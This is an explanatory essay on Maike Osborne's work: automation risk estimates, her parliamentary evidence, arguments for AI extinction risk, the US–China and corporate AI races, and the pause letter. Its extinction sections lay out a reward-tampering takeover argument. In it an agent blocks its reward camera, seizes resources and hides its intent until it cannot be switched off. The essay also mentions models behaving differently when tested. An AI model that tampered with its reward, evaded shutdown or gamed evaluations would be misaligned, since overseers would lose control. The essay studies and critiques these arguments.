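# Maike Osborne (published as Michael Osborne) on AI regulation, the AI race and extinction risk

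## Osborne's career and her views on automation and work

Maike Osborne, who published for most of her career as Michael A. Osborne, is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Oxford and a fellow of Exeter College. She works on Bayesian machine learning, in which a program represents its conclusions as probabilities and revises them with new evidence, so it can also report how uncertain it is. She has used these methods to search for planets around other stars, develop self-driving cars and study how pigeons navigate. In 2016, according to the University of Oxford's *Meeting the needs of society with AI*, she and her colleague Stephen Roberts founded Mind Foundry, a company that puts their laboratory's algorithms to practical use. She later launched the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with Robert Trager and now co-directs it. She also founded Oxford's Bayesian Governance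 Lab, which studies how much anyone can know about an AI system, according to her statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Maike Osborne* page.

Most people outside her field first heard of Osborne through a 2013 paper in which she and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Since 2023 she has argued publicly that advanced AI could end human life, that the race to build it must stop and that democracies must govern it.

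Machine learning means building software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules set by a programmer. No programmer can foresee everything that might happen in city traffic, for example, so engineers collect records of what human drivers did and train software to predict it. In January 2023, Osborne told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that machine learning had taken over so much of AI that people could by and large treat the two as the same thing (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Reinforcement learning means training a system by giving it a numerical reward for the behaviour its makers want. The reward might be the score in a video game or a rating that people give to a chatbot's answers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of these are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict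 the next word and are then trained further, often with reinforcement learning.

### The 2013 study

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning allowed computers to replace people in more than routine work. Economists had long assumed that computers were limited to such work because a programmer can write down its rules. Frey and Osborne thought that, given enough data, almost any task was already technically automatable, whether or not anyone would choose to automate it. The exceptions were tasks that ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks.

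The first difficulty was perception and manipulation. Robots could not reliably find and handle irregular objects in a cluttered place such as a home. Engineers could sometimes avoid the problem, as the warehouse firm Kiva Systems did by sticking bar codes on the floor for its robots to follow. The difficulty with creative intelligence was stating what makes a new thing valuable clearly enough to program it, since generating novelty is easy. Social intelligence covered work like negotiation, persuasion and care, which depends on common sense that people struggle to put into words.

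To quantify this, Frey and Osborne started with O\*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks and required skills. They matched it to 2010 employment figures, which left 702 occupations covering about 97% of US employment. They then labelled 70 of these by hand with a group of machine learning researchers, drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming the relevant data were available, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the 70 occupations whose labels they were most confident about.

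Next they described every occupation by nine O\*NET scores that stood in for the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working conditions represented perception and manipulation, and originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. For social intelligence they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, had to find the pattern linking the nine scores to the 70 labels. It gave each occupation a hidden "automatability" value *f* and converted that into a probability:

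P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A value of zero gives a probability of one half, and higher values bring it closer to one. For *f* the two tried a simple weighted sum of the nine scores and also a Gaussian process, one of Osborne's specialities. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It can capture interactions between the scores without anyone specifying them beforehand, and its predicted probability moves back towards one half for occupations unlike any in the training examples. They trained each version on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different splits. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best Gaussian process scored 0.894 and the weighted sum 0.827.

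That test measures how well the program reproduced the researchers' labels. It cannot tell anyone whether the labels were right.

Finally, they ran the classifier on all 702 occupations and called a probability above 0.7 high risk. These high-risk occupations accounted for 47% of US employment, medium-risk ones for 19% and low-risk ones for 33%. Most transport, office and factory work came out as high risk, as did much service and sales work. Managers, teachers, doctors, engineers and scientists mostly came out as low risk, and better-paid occupations generally had a lower estimated risk.

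### The dispute over the 47%

The figure describes jobs that existed in 2010 and what machines might become able to do in them. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they did not count the new work that technology creates. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, complained that people had read an employment apocalypse into a study that "wasn't even a prediction". The complaint is only partly fair, because in 2013 they had also suggested reading the probability scale as a rough timeline, and had written that the high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two".

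In the best-known criticism, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that machines take over tasks, whereas Frey and Osborne had treated whole occupations as automatable or not. People with the same job title may do quite different work, and even a high-risk job usually includes tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. The three researchers therefore used an international survey in which workers report what they do, estimated how those answers related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated a risk for each worker. They put the share of US jobs at high risk at 9%, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

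Osborne and Frey replied that the lower estimate depended on factors unrelated to whether a machine can do a job, including the worker's sex, education and income. Under that model, a taxi driver with a doctorate is less at risk from self-driving cars than one without. They also doubted that truck drivers differ enough from one another, or cashiers from one another, to explain so large a gap, and pointed out that firms simplify work in order to mechanise it. Farm labourers in 1900 also had varied routines, yet nearly all of them came to work with tractors. A later OECD study, which left out the demographic variables, arrived at 14%. Osborne and Frey responded that their own model was better at predicting labels hidden from it. This is true, but again it shows only that the model agrees with the original 70 judgements.

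Coelli and Borland (2019) severely criticise the Oxford study in *Behind the headline number*, but they support Frey and Osborne on the 9% figure, concluding that differences between workers in the same occupation do not seem to explain why it is so low. The survey sorts people into only 39 broad occupational groups, which appears to blur the contrasts between safe and exposed jobs.

Coelli and Borland have more fundamental objections to the 47% figure. The Oxford group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising on an organisation's performance. Occupations that require more dexterity had a higher estimated probability of automation, which is hard to reconcile with dexterity being a bottleneck. The figure also depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. When Coelli and Borland recalculated it, a cut-off of 0.5 put 64%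 of workers at high risk and a cut-off of 0.9 put 31%.

Coelli and Borland also compared the scores with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. Occupations with higher scores grew more slowly, but the scores explained nothing further once they accounted for whether the work was routine, as economists already did. The number of personal care aides, which had been scored as a high-risk occupation, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. Five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two, and the period ended before chatbots became good. Still, the 47% is probably best understood as a group of machine learning researchers' opinion about 70 jobs, extended in a consistent way to 632 others. Economists have continued to use the scores. In July 2026, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared them with newer ones based on how people use Microsoft's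 Copilot assistant.

### The 2023 reappraisal

By 2023, generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, was doing several things that Frey and Osborne had considered beyond automation in their 2013 paper. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they reexamined the bottlenecks to automation and asked whether they had underestimated its near-term scope.

They conceded the most on social intelligence, now writing that AI can potentially do any task that people can do remotely. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some of its suppliers. They still expected people to do in-person work and manage relationships that take years to build, since a company would be unlikely to trust its biggest customers to a system that makes things up. They expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear, and thought that people who can hold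 an audience's attention in person would become more valuable.

They conceded less on creativity. They thought AI could recombine existing work, which suited it to sequels, but they saw no sign that it could make a conceptual leap, because nobody can say in advance what such a leap should optimise. Their view of physical work hardly changed. They expected machines in the physical world to stay in warehouses and other orderly places, because a car that hallucinates in traffic can kill someone, whereas a chatbot that invents a reference does little harm.

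That October, Frey and Osborne (2023) wrote in a newspaper-style summary, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, that generative AI was "not yet an automation technology", because a person still had to prompt it and then select, check and edit its output. They doubted that this would change without a major breakthrough, because language models had already been trained on much of the internet, computing power was getting harder to increase, and training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost more than $100 million.

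That last argument has held up poorly. Frontier AI has since advanced far beyond GPT-4, and the investment that Frey and Osborne doubted would come has arrived. Earlier in 2023, Osborne had sounded less sure that progress would hit a limit. She remarked in Computer Weekly's *AI interview* that language models had already exceeded expectations and would probably keep doing so. The 2013 paper was also bolder in its prose, predicting that algorithms would learn to write programs to a human's specification and eventually do it better than people, even though its model rated software engineers as low risk. The reappraisal appeared in the *Brown Journal of World Affairs* in February 2024, and Frey and Osborne do not seem to have published a joint revision since.

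### Pay as the greater worry

Osborne now worries less about mass unemployment than about people earning less. Her usual example is taxi driving. Satellite navigation made it worthless to know every street in New York, so when Uber arrived, drivers without that knowledge could compete with those who had spent years acquiring it. The number of jobs did not fall, but Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in 2018 that drivers' hourly earnings dropped by about 10% when Uber entered a city. Osborne adds that the work became less stable.

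She and Frey suspect that language models will do the same to people who write, design or code for a living. The early experiments they cite fit this idea. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster, customer service agents became 14% more productive, and in both cases novices gained most. More people can then do the job adequately, which helps novices but hurts the pay of established workers. The effect on pay also depends on demand. Writers might all keep their incomes if cheaper writing led people to read far more of it, but people have limited time to read.

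Frey and Osborne themselves give an example that weakens the comparison. The first electric street lights made the lamplighter's job so easy that children could do it, but the job disappeared once substations began switching whole districts on and off. Lower pay may likewise be only the first stage before jobs disappear.

Osborne also cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. She told Computer Weekly that it eventually made people richer and cut child mortality, but that English workers' wages did not rise for about 60 years while inequality grew. She defends the Luddites, the textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811, as people facing "very real threats to their livelihoods". Her criticism of the big technology companies starts from the political lesson she draws from this history, that people develop technology in response to incentives and can change those incentives.

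### Her forecast of January 2023

Osborne had taken a more reassuring view when she gave evidence to MPs in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. She said AI was better thought of as a collaborator with human workers than as a replacement. She noted that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that radiologists would be out of work within six years had not come true, and she recommended using AI in the health service for letters and data management. She did claim success for one prediction in her 2013 paper with Frey, which gave fashion models a 98% probability of being automatable. People had laughed at it, she said, but firms were now selling images of digital models.

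When pressed for a forecast, she said that machines would very quickly take over routine, repetitive work and low-level decisions. She said AI was unlikely to compete with people in leadership, mentoring, negotiation and persuasion for some time, and she was confident of that for "at least the next five years", meaning until at least January 2028.

Within months, the forecast looked doubtful as a description of what AI can do. According to the reappraisal, AI was already negotiating with Walmart's suppliers and identifying the phrases most likely to persuade a customer, and it could do most social tasks that people do through a screen. The forecast has held up better for leadership and mentoring, if only because so much of both happens in person.

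The labour-market evidence is less clear. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Other results in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* are mixed. Changes for older workers were minimal. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements fell more steeply in those occupations, but the fall began in 2022, which is early for ChatGPT to have caused it. None of these researchers sorted jobs by how much leading or persuading they involve, so their results cannot settle whether the social side of work still protects people. If anything, a fall in employment among beginners but not their seniors is roughly what one would expect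 if it does, and fits less well with the idea that novices stand to gain most.

AI became persuasive sooner than Osborne expected, but employers and workers have been slower to use it for routine work. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported a study by OpenAI, which sells the technology, on data-entry keyers, bookkeepers and others in the most vulnerable jobs. These workers used AI for three times as large a share of their suitable tasks as people in safer jobs did, but still for only a fraction of what it could in theory do. The main caveat to the 47% figure was already the gap between what can be automated and what actually is automated.

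### The Commons hearing of 25 January 2023

Osborne made that forecast on 25 January 2023, at the first public session of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, opened by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had written for him. Osborne gave evidence by video link and dropped out partway through, when the lights went out at her end. Her fellow witness Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, attended in person. A second panel, with the trade association techUK and a healthcare AI firm, dealt mostly with commercial uses.

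The first panel spent much of its time on bias, policing and medical diagnosis. But Aaron Bell, a member of the committee, had noticed the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in Osborne and Cohen's written evidence, and he asked how realistic they thought such an outcome was.

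## Why Osborne thinks AI could cause human extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bell wondered whether the worry about AI resembled the old fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might accidentally end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had looked closely at the CERN fear and dismissed it, but that AI still seemed concerning however closely they looked. Osborne called the bleak scenario "realistic" and gave her own short argument, recorded in the transcript of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee.

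### The dodo argument

Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- What makes humans special, essentially their intelligence, has let them completely change the face of the Earth.
- AI is an attempt to "bottle" that quality in a technology.
- If the attempt succeeds, AI will pose as much risk to humans as humans have posed to other species, such as the dodo.

She had already told the committee that no law of nature prevents AI from matching human ability. She said that machines at least as capable as people, and very likely far more capable, might arrive this century.

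The dodo is a fair example of one species unintentionally wiping out another. But the sailors who landed on Mauritius had their own appetites, whereas an AI has only the goals its training gives it. The argument is incomplete without a reason to think those goals would conflict with human survival.

Earlier in the session, when the MP Dawn Butler asked her about bias, Osborne said that AI is "meeting the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". She gave the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, then another for rescuing a second child. Soon it seemed to be rescuing children every other day, and an investigation found that it was patrolling the bank and pushing them in.

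She told this story just after describing an Amazon hiring algorithm that favoured men, and she called it a problem with AI in general. On this view, a familiar fault could lead to extinction if the system were powerful enough.

The Parisians could find out what the dog was doing and stop it, but Cohen gave MPs an example in which the trainer is weaker than the animal. Someone with a bag of treats can train a dog, he said, but a bear in the woods would probably take the bag by force. He thought that AI much smarter than people might likewise take control of the process that rewards it. When Osborne next spoke, she endorsed everything he had said.

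### The 2022 paper on reward

The bear was a simplified version of an argument that the two had already published with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent, a program that chooses actions, observes what happens and learns about its goal from what it observes. The Parisians rewarded their dog for the wrong thing, but the paper deals with a harder case, in which the agent goes wrong even though people never give a mistaken reward.

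Cohen and Hutter explained the reasoning with a thought experiment in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Nobody can program a complete model of the real world into the agent, so it has to work out for itself what determines the reward. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen so far:

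μ_dist: reward = the number on the box

μ_prox: reward = the number the camera sees

A rational agent with a long future has good reason to find out which is right. It can easily test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes μ_dist. After that, the agent does best by keeping a 1 in front of the camera forever.

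The agent would never finish protecting the camera, because more energy can always reduce the chance that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or human interference will damage it. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that such an agent would still act to raise its chance of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and Cohen and Hutter concluded that they would get none if they had to compete for it with a sufficiently advanced agent.

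The conclusion depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs a test when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the explanation of reward that its makers intended.
4. It can test the competing explanations cheaply.
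5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument against some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. The relevant achievement here is gaining lasting control of the reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent, in this case humanity, if winning is possible.

The argument clearly does not apply to some kinds of AI. A program that has only seen chessboards has little reason to consider that it is running on a computer on Earth that scores its games. For an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, the experiment would take too long to be worthwhile. Cohen has also designed a theoretical pessimistic agent that would not run it. A program that only imitates people, such as a language model trained only to predict text, has no incentive to seize anything, but further training with reinforcement learning can introduce one. Cohen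 thought developers might limit the danger by keeping the model's behaviour close to the human text it first imitated, but he expected them to do less of this as reinforcement learning improved.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated the overall danger if someone deploys human-level AI by 2070. Deliberately leaning towards optimism, he gave a 48% chance that people would stop anyone from deploying the dangerous kind, through laws or otherwise. He added 3% for developers all being careful without laws and 10% for every dangerously capable agent happening to break at least one of the six assumptions. That left at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Osborne gave MPs no probability.

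### Do trained agents seek reward?

The six assumptions take for granted that the agent is trying to get reward, and this is the main point of dispute. Researchers use the term "reward-seeking" for pursuing the reward signal itself instead of the task it was meant to encourage. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner strongly disagrees that very capable agents will generally do this. Developers use reward to adjust a program, and the adjusted program need not pursue reward or even represent it. One of the podcast's hosts compared this to breeding from whichever dog in a litter does a trick best. After many generations, the dogs would be excellent at the trick without knowing that anyone had selected them for it.

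Cohen answers by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the score to learn what counts as success in each game, which amounts to pursuing reward deliberately. He argues that it would then find the same strategy effective elsewhere. His opponents point out that people do not spend their lives maximising dopamine, the brain's supposed equivalent of reward. Cohen replies that people are a poor guide to a machine trained by reward alone, because evolution gave them many innate drives.

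Cohen's example shows that a capable agent must be able to think about where its reward comes from, but it is less convincing about what the agent would then want. A person, for example, can understand how an exam is marked and still care about the subject. Turner has since limited the essay's argument to methods that adjust a program's behaviour directly, without giving it an explicit model of the world. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* thinks the argument fails even for these methods, because a program trained by them can develop its own learning procedure.

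When Osborne and Cohen spoke to MPs, the argument was almost entirely theoretical. Experiments on trained models cannot easily settle it, because a model might pursue reward only when that helps it achieve some other goal. Turner makes this point on the website TurnTrout and adds that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show which motive the model has. Even if a model valued reward for its own sake, the paper's conclusion would not follow unless the model could also seize the machinery that supplies the reward.

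### The comparison with corporations

Osborne's public case relies less on the paper than on a comparison between AI and corporations. She told Computer Weekly in 2023 that corporations have already reshaped the world, not always to the public good. A corporation brings many people together to process more information than any one of them could, and an AI can grow in a similar way. A corporation also tends to pursue a narrow goal, such as shareholder value, at the expense of others. Her example was Volkswagen, which US authorities caught in 2015 using software to get its diesel cars through emissions tests. She asked how much more harm an AI with comparable or greater abilities might do than people organised as a company.

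Osborne thinks AI could cause human extinction without malice. She is concerned about how AI connects to systems that already spread information and make decisions across the world, where even a slightly wrong goal could do great damage. A capable enough AI could also persuade people to act for it. In her University of Oxford profile she raises the possibility that AI could make biological threats worse, and she worries about proposals to bring it into nuclear command and control. In both cases the means of mass killing would exist without AI, so the danger does not depend on an AI taking over the world by itself.

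The comparison makes misaligned goals easier to picture, but it also suggests a more hopeful conclusion than Osborne's, because regulators caught Volkswagen, and companies depend on staff, customers and courts that can turn against them. Her argument depends on AI escaping such checks, and the Volkswagen case alone gives little reason to think it would. The case does resemble a concern she raised later, in her Future of Life Institute profile, that AI systems may behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly when their software detected a test.

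### The Statement on AI Risk and its critics

On 30 May 2023 Osborne joined AI researchers and executives in signing the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

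The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. Osborne clearly thought it could. She said in *Hundreds of tech leaders call for world to treat AI as danger* (2023) that because people understand AI so poorly, it might become "a kind of new competing organism on the planet", an invasive species that we designed.

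Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that the signatories had not described a single scenario that would kill eight billion people. He said unemployment and misinformation would not, and he thought it was up to the signatories to be specific. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, he warned that such wording was bound to cause alarm.

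Osborne had a better answer available than most signatories, since she had co-written a paper that describes a path to extinction. But Cristianini would probably first question a gap in that path. Cohen and colleagues explain why an agent would try to take control of the world's resources, but not how it would do so. They assume that an achievement nobody can rule out is probably possible. Cohen defends this by comparing it to chess, where a player can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without knowing which moves the opponent will use to win. The comparison is reasonable if the world is enough like a game, but Osborne herself had warned the committee not to read too much into AI's success at games, because their rules are clear and the real world is messy.

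Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, said there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". In October 2023, Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor at Oxford, said in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* that extrapolation often does no better than chance, so thinking about long-term risks without data was unlikely to achieve much. He wanted researchers to study the failures of existing systems, such as robotaxis. In a comment on the same page, Osborne welcomed democratic governance of AI and did not address Tarassenko's objection.

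She has since conceded part of it. In the profile, she describes the evidence about what today's models can do as "thin and poorly calibrated", and she has made measuring what they can do the focus of her research. But she still calls AI "a real existential threat". She treats the shortage of evidence as a reason for concern, whereas Tarassenko saw it as a reason to concentrate on the short term. She does not say in the profile what evidence would change her mind.

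Studying existing systems, as Tarassenko proposed, can show whether AI already pursues the goals people state over the ones they intend. The theory in the 2022 paper is harder to test this way. Cohen told MPs that a much smarter AI would avoid raising any alarm while people could still switch it off. If so, a very dangerous AI would be expected to have as clean a record as a safe one.

### Distraction and the press

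Other critics objected to the focus on extinction. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called it a "dangerous distraction" that shifts responsibility from the companies building AI to the technology itself. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz worried that it drew attention away from the erosion of democracy, which some chief executives would prefer not to face.

This is an unfair description of Osborne. She spent much of the hearing on bias and policing. She told Computer Weekly that AI had already led to wrongful arrests and to people losing welfare benefits, and she blames the large technology firms by name. In her profile she also argues that safer AI is needed today, in fields from healthcare to defence. This doesn't settle whether talk of extinction crowds out everything else in public debate, and Osborne does not seem to have replied to Aitken or Véliz on that point.

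Press coverage of the hearing gives their complaint some support. Reporters concentrated on extinction, and several of them misattributed or altered what the witnesses said:

| Report | What it printed | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* | Osborne said AI could become as good at "outfoxing us geopolitically" as it is at games | Cohen said this |
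| Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI* | The Oxford researchers warned that AI could "kill everyone" | Cohen said "it could kill everyone", though Osborne later endorsed his evidence |
| Sunday Observer's *AI could kill off the human race* (2023) | Osborne warned of systems "eliminating the whole human race" | She spoke of a technology that "perhaps eliminates all human life" |

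Osborne's remark was about what might happen if a company built an AI to eliminate its competitors and the AI did not stop there.

### How soon

Matthias Holweg, a professor at Oxford's business school, dismissed existential fears in the same collection of comments as Tarassenko. He said AI was several key stages of development away from becoming that powerful and had no credible path to sentience. Osborne's argument doesn't require sentience, only an AI that pursues goals effectively. But her view on timing had been close to his. In January 2023 she told MPs that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence" and that human-level AI was not an immediate prospect. She noted that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do.

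That description is out of date, because frontier AI has advanced far beyond the ChatGPT of early 2023. Her broader forecast, that human-level AI might come this century, covers decades still to come. Cohen gave the committee a similarly wide range for when the kind of AI he feared might arrive, with a small chance that it would come within five years and some chance that it would take more than another 60.

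Osborne gives no new date in her profile, but she discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces its own successors. She calls whether and how fast this will happen perhaps the most consequential open question in AI governance. She worries that AI could then improve faster than people can oversee it.

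## Why Osborne wants the AI race stopped

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build more capable AI first. Osborne thinks this makes AI more dangerous, because developers in a hurry drop precautions and leave less time for anyone to check their work. When Aaron Bell asked her in January 2023 which factor would matter most to AI's future, she agreed that regulation was key and immediately raised the need to prevent arms races. She thought two were already under way, one among technology companies and one between the United States and China.

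### The race between companies

A company loses little by holding a product back until it is safer, as long as its competitors do the same. Once a rival releases something similar, the company may lose customers with every month of testing, and managers start to see safeguards as delays. Osborne thought ChatGPT had put Google under this pressure. She told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Google had called back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and had said publicly that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI tools. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* presented her evidence as a warning about falling standards across the industry.

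Google then demonstrated its own chatbot, Bard, but the demonstration went wrong and Google's share price fell sharply. Osborne described the fall to Computer Weekly as a consequence of the looser approach. The example is slightly awkward for her, since investors punished Google for being careless, and that gives companies a reason to take more care. But everyone could see this mistake at once, and it was Google that lost value. Osborne said she did not mind which company won. She was more concerned that, with such a powerful technology, "cutting corners can actually lead to real harms for society at large". Users could already easily get ChatGPT to produce hate speech, and she expected people to rely on chatbots in places where they would do great damage. A falling share price does little to prevent that sort of harm, because the company suffers so little of it.

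The Google case is evidence that a leading company was willing to accept more risk under pressure. Osborne did not tell MPs which safeguards Google had dropped.

### The race between the United States and China

Greg Clark called "arms race" a metaphor and asked Osborne what she literally meant. She replied that it is literally an arms race because AI is a military technology. It can control drones and recognise objects in satellite images, and whichever country masters a technique first may gain enormous strategic advantages.

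The argument depends mostly on the last claim. Armies also use lorries, but a country would not fear defeat because a rival got a better lorry a year earlier. If being second in AI were nearly as good as being first, a government could safely wait. Osborne said only that the advantage "may" be enormous, and gave no estimate of how long it would last.

The investor Ian Hogarth, whom Computer Weekly quoted alongside Osborne's evidence, had already predicted such a contest in 2018. He expected governments to support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent, which he called "AI nationalism".

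Osborne also worries that the race could help start a conventional war. Taiwan makes the chips behind most AI development, and it is already one of the most likely places for a conflict involving China. She says in her University of Oxford profile that research funding could usefully go towards easing this situation and developing alternative forms of AI. Her Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has research programmes on China, AI diplomacy and hardware governance.

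The race between states makes the race between companies harder to stop. A government can slow its own companies by law, but it will hesitate if it thinks a foreign rival will carry on.

### Playing for time

Osborne recommended the precautionary principle to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and wanted to delay the most advanced AI for as long as possible. Under this principle, governments should act against a serious possible harm before the evidence for it is conclusive. It suits someone who thinks the evidence about AI is thin and the worst outcome is extinction. But it doesn't specify when the delay should end, and delay has a drawback by Osborne's own account, since she told Computer Weekly that AI was essential for meeting many of this century's challenges.

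Her later work suggests that the time gained by a delay would be for improving how we measure the safety of advanced AI. Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to do this in *Flying blind into the AI age*, and she says that the ability to measure these systems is falling behind the ability to build them. A delay would help much more if measurement caught up than if everyone resumed where they had stopped.

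Bell doubted that countries could regulate the danger away. He said that doing so would surely take global rules, which nobody would necessarily have to follow. Cohen answered with a thought experiment about a button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but kills everyone if someone presses it. If everyone understands this, there is no space race to reach it. He thought that countries that shared an understanding of AI could similarly ban the dangerous designs and still get extraordinary economic value from safer ones.

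As Cohen describes it, the button needs no treaty or inspectors, because nobody has anything to gain by cheating. But real governments would be much less certain. Even Cohen's own estimate of the danger from AI, at least 39%, leaves a good chance that whoever presses the button wins. Suppose that it kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise gives dominance. Let *V* be how much a state values dominance and *D* how bad it considers extinction, both compared with leaving things as they are. If the state expects its rival to stay away, it gains on average by pressing when

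*p* < *V* / (*V* + *D*)

A state that considers extinction nine times as bad as dominance is good would therefore press at any risk below 10%. Two governments could agree on the evidence and still act differently because one cares more about winning. If a state expects its rival to press, holding back seems pointless, because the state would still face the same risk of extinction and would lose the contest if everyone survived.

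So a real agreement needs rivals who believe the danger is high and can check whether the others are complying. But if racing raises *p*, as Osborne's account of dropped safeguards implies, a state that slows down may make everyone safer, including itself, even without full compliance.

Checking would be difficult because a dangerous AI can look much like a harmless one, whereas a mission to Mars is hard to hide. Osborne also notes on her Future of Life Institute page that any claim about a system's safety becomes less reliable as its developers update it. An inspector's report might be out of date within weeks.

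### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Osborne took some hope from the regulation of nuclear weapons. She told MPs that the world had been "pretty good" at regulating their use for several decades, even though a country that used them successfully might gain a similar strategic advantage. If governments came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, she said, they might arrive at a similar framework.

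The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it first appears. Governments built nuclear weapons in very large numbers and have mostly refrained from using them. Osborne wants governments not to build the most dangerous AI at all, because she fears it could act without anyone deciding to use it. The treaties that discourage more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, but they let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals, whereas an AI agreement would above all have to bind the leaders in AI.

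She has since become more guarded about the precedent. In her Oxford profile she warns against taking too much confidence from 60 years of surviving with nuclear weapons, because people must go on living alongside massive arsenals. A simple calculation supports her warning. If the chance of nuclear catastrophe were 1% every year, the world would have about a 55% chance of getting through 60 years without one, and the next 60 years would be just as dangerous. The world's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that the yearly risk is much lower than 1%.

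### The pause letter

Two months after the hearing, Osborne signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly.

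During those months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The organisers said in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that they did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale. As precedents, the letter listed restraint on human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and research that makes viruses more dangerous.

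Osborne is on the published list of prominent signatories, and the letter cites her 2022 paper with Cohen and Hutter among its evidence of profound risk. But the reasons she gave in Cherwell's *Oxford professors join Musk and Wozniak in call for six month pause* had little to do with extinction. She mentioned "targeted propaganda, misinformation and crime", and said it would be necessary to tackle the harms from these models if regulation failed to keep up. Her Oxford profile describes the open letters she signed that year as protests against the rapid, unregulated change driven by companies such as Microsoft and Google.

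The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor objected to that concern about propaganda in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They argued that disinformation had always been harder to distribute than to produce. Capable open models had been available for a while, and no prominent disinformation campaign had used them. They were more worried about people trusting chatbots that make mistakes, citing the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted by an automated tool. A pause on new models would not affect tools already in use.

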